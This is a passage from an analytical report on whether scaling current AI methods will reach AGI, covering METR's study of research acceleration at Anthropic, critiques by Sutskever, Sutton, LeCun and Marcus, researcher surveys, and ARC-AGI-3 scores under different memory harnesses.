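A ceiling effect can't explain the last two rows, since both scores leave plenty of room for improvement. The changes OpenAI made did not raise all the scores together, and because it made several at once, the table can't show how much of the gains came from scale.

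Anthropic's Mythos models raise the same problem. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, and that its strong results might come from an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not sustain. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores is consistent with this explanation. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of earlier models, equal to about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, scored only one point above the trend.

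### Inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal records, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether the company's use of AI in its own research was the cause. Over 11 weeks they studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training computation. They also interviewed staff.

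Their main public measure is the same index of benchmark scores. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. From all the evidence, METR's staff settled on "about twice", and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

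METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI's help with research, though it calls that number very uncertain. The timing fits that explanation, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours unaided, as Rodriguez notes in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Employees' own estimates are less useful. In interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, those using the best internal model estimated that they were working at around 12 times their normal productivity, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered quickly and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same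 amount.

Most of the evidence is missing from the public version because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its conclusions and say that redactions had affected them. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that full disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement for the study's most important causal claim.

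Anthropic kept using more computation, and METR found only that this growth did not accelerate. Suppose that before October 2025 growing computation had supplied half of each year's progress and everything else the other half. If computation went on supplying the same amount, everything else would have had to rise from 0.5 to 1.4 for the total to rise from 1 to 1.9. So the study is good evidence that something besides scale can greatly speed up progress, but it does not show how Anthropic's models would have fared if computation had stopped growing.

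Some evidence suggests they would have fared worse. In a newsletter on progress in AI software, Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation to reach the same loss at 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some improvements evidently help more at larger scale, so better research and bigger training runs may depend on each other. These experiments were tiny by current standards, though, and the effect could change at the size of a real training run.

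The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known objection to the 1.9 figure. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and Ord argues that such runs bring a one-time jump. With that jump accounted for, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic left unredacted. METR has seen the computation records and Ord hasn't, which gives METR's conclusion some weight, but outsiders can't check how the records fit with the scores.

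METR also says its estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to grade and Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI show much slower growth on messy real work than the benchmarks suggest. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so this evidence does not directly contradict METR's estimate. It still matters for AGI, because the scaling hypothesis must also hold for work that no program can grade.

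### Running out of data, power or money

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14), or about 3 × 10^28 operations, over a thousand times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The supply of text therefore still allows some very large training runs. But developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run, which uses up the text sooner.

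Developers can also get more out of the data and computing power they have. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on new text. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that most recent gains in efficiency may come from better data, including text written by models. A small model can also learn from a larger one's output with little computation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. But this method requires a better model to copy from, so it helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead.

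Sevilla and colleagues judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that, given likely supplies of power and chips, a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Better software also reduces the computation needed. The best guess in the Epoch newsletter is that the computation required for a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50, though its author calls the evidence shoddy.

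METR looked for shortages of data, computation and ideas at Anthropic and found none likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. Its staff are not confident in this, because their view changed several times as they learned more. Even if they are right, a year of uninterrupted progress is much less than the scaling hypothesis requires if AGI is several more factors of 100 away.

### Has the age of scaling ended?

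Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was one of the earliest believers in scale. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He did not think increasing scale another 100-fold would transform everything.

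His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. They do very well on tests, but when asked to fix a bug in a program, they may introduce a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, bring back the first. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and does worse in a later career than a more gifted student who practised for 100. On this view, reinforcement learning aimed at tests gives models a lot of practice but does little to improve their ability to generalise.

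Events since then support part of this. Epoch reported in its newsletter that abilities improved over a year in which training computation grew little, and METR's study suggests that faster research drove progress at Anthropic. This is roughly what we would expect in an age of research. But the research has mostly improved the existing approach, which Yann LeCun and other opponents of language models expected to stall. Believers in scaling can also argue that better data and algorithms amount to more training, because they raise what Epoch calls effective compute (the actual computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency). This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because if every discovery counts as scaling, "scale is enough" no longer rules out the need for a new idea.

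Sutskever's complaint about generalisation is harder to answer, because nearly all the favourable evidence so far comes from the kind of test he distrusts.

### The price of each further step

Ord objects to reinforcement learning because of how much compute it takes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models. In these charts, raising a mathematics score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times more inference or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Combining this with Jones's work on Hex and a similar estimate from Epoch, Ord reckoned that matching the benefit of 100 times more pretraining would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

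Early on, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total training budget. If it takes up 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%. Once it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord argued that leading developers had nearly reached that point, so the gains available for a small increase in the total budget had almost run out.

The weak spot in Ord's argument is its evidence, a few charts of one company's early models on one kind of problem. The rate of return in those charts isn't fixed, since better practice tasks and algorithms could improve it, and a stronger pretrained model may learn more from each attempt. Ord expected the slowdown mostly from 2027 onwards, so progress after 2026 will test his argument better than the fast progress through 2026 does.

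*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, draws a different conclusion from diminishing returns, arguing that the advantage of the biggest spenders will shrink and that models built on modest budgets will come close to the best. In the earlier example, a developer with 100 times more computation than a rival has a loss of 1.87 against the rival's 1.96, a lead of 0.09. If both then get 100 times more, the lead falls to 0.04, even though the richer developer still has 100 times as much computation as the rival.

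This is sound as a statement about loss, but whether abilities also converge depends on how they relate to loss. In a 50-step task, a tiny advantage on each step can decide whether the work is usable. The transformer experiments are also evidence against convergence, since improvements that help more at larger scale would favour whoever has the most computers. Even if the meek models do catch up, the models they catch up with might already be AGI. Diminishing returns make each step towards AGI more expensive, but the formula has no term for how many steps are left.

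## The case that something essential is missing

Other researchers think no number of such steps would be enough, because today's systems lack something that more training of the usual kind can't supply. They disagree about what is missing. Some blame the architecture, the way a network stores and combines information. Others blame the training objective, which defines success during training, or poor data efficiency, meaning that a system learns too little from each example. Developers can often try a new objective on an existing network, but a new architecture usually means starting again. Poor data efficiency is more a symptom than a cause, so researchers who blame it still have to find out why models learn so little from each example.

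### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his case on practical experience. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast, and had found it hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them. He rated the models about five out of ten at jobs such as tidying a transcript, but was more bothered that they didn't improve. A human editor who starts at that level gets better by noticing past mistakes and what the audience liked. Patel compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, sending each one away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

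Developers can train a model for almost any particular skill. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

Patel's argument is much stronger for knowledge that only one workplace needs than for widely used skills such as Excel. One training run on Excel serves every accountant who uses it, and the training can pay for itself in a year even if it is useless afterwards. Practice in many environments might also be how a model becomes quick at learning new ones. But nobody will build a practice environment to teach a model that a certain client always pays two invoices in one transfer. If Patel is right, a model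 with unlimited time and every tool would still be no better at a job that depends on such knowledge on its hundredth day than on its first.

Patel thinks the missing piece is continual learning, which is partly a matter of data efficiency, since a worker may see each oddity only once. He doesn't insist on a new architecture. In the December essay, he expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He has since changed his forecast. After METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted Patel's latest update among those towards shorter timelines in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). A shorter timeline is compatible with Patel's argument, since continual learning might arrive sooner.

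### Goals and consequences

Richard Sutton's objection applies earlier, to the training objective used in pretraining. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that a model trained to imitate text learns what a person would say, but not what would happen as a result. Sutton doesn't count predicting a token as a goal because it changes nothing outside the model, and without a goal, no action is better than another.

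It is a fair description of pretraining, but developers now add reinforcement learning, which depends on how a model's attempts turn out. In a reply recorded the next month, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning work together, and that imitating text is itself a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but were not a dead end for civilisation. Patel expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton wants.

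By 2026 Sutton had shifted his emphasis to what happens after a model is released. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and Javed, his former student and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, complain mainly that a released model's weights never change. Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. They base this view on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

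On this view, training on computer-generated data doesn't help much, because people have to understand a task before they can generate good data for it. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well, Javed replied that teams of engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them. He has a point, but his reply also implies that the method works wherever someone will pay the engineers, which could cover a lot of valuable work.

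Sutton explains the success of AI in mathematics in a similar way. In Go or a formal proof, people already know exactly what each move does, so the system can plan without first learning how its world works. His claim that no system in the field had learned a model of its world and then planned with it is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned to predict the results of moves in chess, Go and Atari games without having the rules, and planned with those predictions. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend. Sutton also scoffed at the idea of getting PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns, but GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score suggests that models with frozen weights now have it, at least in mathematics.

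Letting a model keep learning is harder than it sounds. If a developer updates all the weights on a single new example, the update damages what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor gets around this by collecting data from many users and updating its models on large batches. But that does little for one user who wants to teach the model something specific. Sutton thinks the right algorithm would cure the problem, and he describes two parts of it:

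- Each weight gets its own step size, which sets how far an update can move it. The system learns these step sizes as it goes, and most become tiny, so a new example changes only a few weights.
- The algorithm keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful. Sutton's group calls this method continual backprop.

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary networks a long series of image-classification tasks and found that the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Continual backprop, which adds fresh units, prevented this. The published evidence for the method doesn't show that a large model could use it to absorb new facts without losing old ones, which is a different problem.

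Javed does not think developers could add these algorithms to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. If Javed is right, neither better conditions nor a little more training would turn today's models into general intelligence. This makes Oak Lab's position nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's.

### Learning more from less

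In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever argues that people generalise better than models because they have a better way of learning. This report discussed his point that models generalise worse earlier, as an objection to scaling.

Sutskever concludes that people are probably better at learning in general than models, and don't just have a head start from evolution. He accepts that such a head start explains why people learn quickly in areas like sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and even a five-year-old, who has seen little of the world, can probably recognise cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming, and people still learn these from far fewer examples than models need.

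This argument is good but has a gap. People designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds, so some of the head start may come from that design. Evolution could also have given people general habits of thought that happen to help with algebra.

Comparisons of experience are even harder to interpret. The Transformer magazine article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) compares the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of learners with the 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the ratio is over 100,000 to 1. But 200 million miles is how far the cars have driven, not how far they needed to drive to learn, and human learners already have years of practice at seeing and moving before their first lesson.

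Sutskever suspects that part of the answer is a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, which training then applies to every step. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

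He doesn't think a value function is the whole answer, because training could achieve the same things without one, only more slowly. He thinks the missing piece is some principle of learning that would improve data efficiency. He has ideas about this principle but declined to discuss them, so nobody outside his company can assess it. He allows that neurons may do more computation than people assume, which would make the principle harder to copy. If he is right, then even with every limit lifted, models should still do badly on tasks that differ from their training and that no one can write a program to grade.

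His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Sutskever argues that this is enough, because researchers can usually show that a new idea works without the largest computers. According to him, no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips of the kind available in 2017. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would know little at first and then go out and learn medicine or programming, rather than one that already knows every job. This is close to what Patel wants.

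### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, told a news agency that he thinks scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). His main reason is that people learn how the world works mostly by watching it and acting in it, and never write most of it down. He has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about 10 bytes a second, or about 10^15 bytes in total. That is some 50 times the text in a large training set of 10^13 tokens at two bytes each.

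Byte counts prove little, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. One of LeCun's predictions from this argument has failed. In a 2022 podcast with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table will move if you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 got such questions right the following year. Text evidently contains more physics than LeCun thought, at least of the kind a model can use to answer written questions, though this doesn't show that a model could use it to control a body.

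Today's models also train on images, so the objection that they learn only from text is weaker than it was. LeCun's deeper objection is to predicting raw data. In a video of a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will flutter, and a system that has to predict every pixel wastes effort on such details. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network compresses the visible part of a scene into an abstract description, and another predicts the abstract description of the missing part, so the system never has to reconstruct the leaves. Despite its name, JEPA mainly changes the training objective, since Meta built its video version, V-JEPA, out of transformers. LeCun's full plan does add new architecture, including a part that compares possible actions by predicting their results.

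Early results are promising but narrow. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the model could pick up and move objects it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on models that predict the effects of actions. Transformer reports that the company hopes to extend them beyond the physical world to plans such as launching a product in a new market. If LeCun is right, language models will keep failing at unfamiliar physical work and at long plans whose effects they can't look up or test. Software projects already seem to be a poor example of such plans, given how well models did in the day-long competitions described earlier.

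In 2026 LeCun still maintained that language models aren't intelligent. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he argued that intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, rather than by accumulated knowledge or skills. This definition is reasonable, but it makes his position harder to test, because a critic who doesn't say in advance which problems count as new can attribute any success to training.

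### Symbols and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to the architecture. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that ordinary neural networks lack operations over variables. A variable is a placeholder such as *x*, and a rule like *f*(*x*) = *x* applies to every value of *x*, including values the learner has never seen. Marcus trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Most people who saw those examples would also copy odd numbers correctly. The networks got the last digit of odd numbers wrong because that digit had always been 0 in training.

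A program with an explicit copy instruction can't make this mistake. Marcus therefore thinks reliable reasoning needs the strengths of neural networks combined with symbolic machinery, meaning explicit variables, rules and records of individual things. More data would leave fewer unfamiliar cases, but in his view the model would still make errors in those, however much time or memory it had.

Marcus's forecasts about progress have been poor. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In an October 2025 lecture, posted online in March 2026 and described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he said scaling laws were only observed trends, like Moore's law, and that the trend had begun to fade. He is right that an observed trend can end, but Epoch and METR both found faster progress in 2026, even if much of it came from things other than larger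 pretraining runs. His claim about reliability doesn't depend on these forecasts, and the evidence from ordinary work, covered in a later section, is more favorable to it.

Defenders of current systems reply to Marcus that a model prone to mistakes in long multiplication can write and run a short program, just as a person can use a calculator. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus answers that this concedes his point. A programming language uses variables and exact rules, so a network that needs one to be reliable is part of the hybrid he has recommended for decades.

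This correctly describes the combined system, and it fits Harding and Sharadin's view of such systems. But the optimists can concede it without weakening their position much. Programming languages already existed, and developers connected them to models with fairly ordinary software, without the change of direction that Marcus thought the field needed. The language model also has to work out which program to write, which is much of the difficulty. Marcus still has a case when it comes to problems that nobody can turn into a program. For example, an accountant's system can use code to add up a ledger without error and still misjudge whether a client's explanation for a missing receipt is plausible.

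Tools only partly answer the other objections. Running code shows a model the consequences of what it wrote, as Sutton wants, but the lesson is lost when the session resets unless something saves it. Saved notes might substitute for the on-the-job learning Patel describes, and a later section covers tests of this. A good simulator could stand in for LeCun's world model, but engineers would have to build it first. Data efficiency seems the hardest problem for a harness to address, because giving a model more examples compensates for slow learning without making it faster.

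### How many researchers agree

The best-known figure on expert opinion comes from the *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

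The wording also matters because "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, while "scaling up" leaves out new ideas. So someone who expected AGI in five years with the help of one discovery could honestly have answered "very unlikely". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds roughly this view. In January 2026 he said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and Fortune (2026) lists continual learning and learning from a few examples among the gaps he named. The Decoder reported that a few months later he thought AGI was possible within five years.

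The AAAI respondents who chose reasoning gave Marcus some support. Nearly 62% of them thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. They answered before most of the progress described in this report, so their answers reflect opinion in early 2025 and are poor evidence about current systems.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,580 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The group doesn't know why the gap is so large, and the gap makes either date hard to take literally.

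Opinion may have shifted since. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. The sample is small, and the results can't be compared directly with the 76% because the question was different. Oddly, about 22% said AGI already exists, which is more than the 19% who said current methods are enough, so at least a few respondents believe AGI exists but did not say that current methods are enough to produce it.

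Even if the majority is right, the wait for a new discovery could be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *T* years a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least another *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of a discovery of similar size within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a discovery as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the rule gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Developers could also scale up a new method quickly because they already have the computers.

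The rule is weak because it estimates when some discovery of that size will arrive, and that discovery might not be the one AGI needs. If Patel and Marcus are both right, AGI needs at least two discoveries. According to the essay, developers also have little reason to risk a new approach while the present one keeps improving, which could delay the search for whatever is missing.

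## What happened when a model was allowed to keep its reasoning between moves

Patel's complaint that models never improve at a job is partly about forgetting. In 2026 OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation tested the effect of forgetting on a small scale. Each ran a model through the same puzzle games twice, once with software that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and once with software that kept it. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026 as the newest test in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus series. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the series, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation.

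### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 hand-designed games, each divided into levels. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A person sees a grid of coloured squares, and a model gets the same grid as text. The player chooses one of a few numbered actions or clicks on a square, looks at what changed, and tries again. In a game called cd82, for example, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a pattern at the top left.

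ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four skills that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. The designers left cultural knowledge that a language model could use out of the games. At least two people without special training have solved every game.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the model takes, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. The squaring is meant to make brute-force trial and error nearly worthless, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game affect the score, so the model can reason between moves without lowering it.

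ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. At first it used the second-best of ten first-time players. In April 2026 it switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15 times the baseline, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Scores from the March launch, when every model got less than 1%, were therefore measured against a stricter standard than later ones.

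OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is below 100% because the median used for scoring covers only people who finished the level. A player who needs 1.4 times as many actions as that median loses half the points, and one who gives up on a level gets nothing for it.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. Official scores come from 55 others, called semi-private because ARC Prize shows them to the companies' models during testing but doesn't publish them. The public games are deliberately easier. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones.

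### What the official harness threw away

In spring 2026 the best models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and found that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory. In one game it cleared the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character, and it never recovered when the second level required pushing. GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any theory. In a game where two objects move as mirror images, it identified the mirroring but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

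This analysis prompted OpenAI to look at how its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames much of the model's confusion on two features of the official harness:

- After each action, the harness discarded the model's private chain of thought. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
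- When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, so Sol also lost its record of early moves.

An accountant in this position could see their last few entries, with a scribbled note beside each, and have no idea why they had made them.

OpenAI then ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

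This is a good test of a removable limit because the weights stayed the same, and the text that the new harness kept was the model's own, so it could not have given away the answer. Sol also used fewer tokens, so more time to think can't explain the gain. OpenAI turned on the two settings one at a time and saw an improvement each time, but it published a score only for both together, so readers can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from each. It also measured the context limit in tokens instead of characters, which it says makes little difference because nearly all the text is grids in which each character is one token.

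GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% is even harder to interpret than Sol's. ARC Prize noticed that under its original prompt, OpenAI's and Google's models replied with only the name of an action. If the harness was also discarding their private reasoning, none of their reasoning carried over from one move to the next. On 1 June ARC Prize announced a new prompt stating that models could carry notes forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, evidently including GPT-5.5, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5's failure to settle on a theory may have come partly from losing its earlier reasoning. This explains Opus 4.7's failures much less well, since that model kept holding on to a bad idea.

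### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two ways, this time on the semi-private games. One test used the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. The other used the provider adapter, which relies on the developer's own memory features for the model. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each test at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

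| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

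Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal in the standard harness, probably because thinking hard before each move made up for some of what the model had forgotten. Forgetting also raised costs, with the standard runs costing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the adapter runs at the same effort setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times as fast.

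In the bottom row, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even though effort was set to "none", so Astra should have produced little or no private reasoning for the adapter to keep. Most of that gain probably came from the way the adapter keeps and summarises the rest of the conversation, which suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the adapter's effect.

Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. One guess is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort thinks in private and loses that reasoning between moves. This would fit the idea that what a model remembers matters more in these games than how long it thinks.

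The standard harness kept visible notes and discarded private reasoning in both July and September, so it seems to have stayed the same in the respect that matters here. Other details have changed. In June the harness carried out the last action a model mentioned in its reply, while ARC Prize now documents a structured format, and the harness prompts the model again if a reply doesn't fit it. The foundation also became more willing to spend, from a limit of $10,000 per model in June to more than $20,000 for each of Astra's standard runs. These changes make it risky to compare Sol and Astra too precisely in the standard harness, but they don't affect the comparison between Astra's scores in the two harnesses.

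Astra also beat the human baseline. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But even the cheapest adapter run works out at about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### How much came from the limit and how much from the model

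Sol and Astra played different games, so their scores can't be compared directly. With its memory restored, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier set, below the estimated 48% for an average tester. Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7% on the harder set with the limit still in place, so it did better despite both disadvantages. ARC Prize's own list still gives GPT-5.6 only its original semi-private score of 7.78%.

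Lifting the limit closed about 29% of the gap between Sol's score and a perfect one, and practically all of the gap for Astra. The limit had held both models back, and Sol's official score badly understated its reasoning. But Sol also lacked something that Astra had and that better memory within a game did not provide. In Aschenbrenner's terms, Astra had a larger overhang, and OpenAI had to build a new model to create it.

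The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore half right. Astra wouldn't have scored 99.9% in the standard harness. But Sol used the same two memory settings and scored far lower, so the harness doesn't fully explain Astra's score.

Other companies' models show a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores that the foundation released on 4 December. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness. The same model scored 81.2% in the standard harness, so the higher score presumably comes from the adapter.

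| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

Anthropic's results also show that changing a model's weights can raise its score a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% at the start of June, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, 20 times as much, on 24 July, before ARC Prize introduced the provider adapter. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, so its best score might have been higher. By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a verified score of 72.44%, though again without a label for the harness.

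The newer models may have gained a general ability to learn unfamiliar games, or they may have had practice at games like these. The format had been public since March, so developers could have built similar games and trained on them without seeing the semi-private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for the practice explanation from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 there too, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

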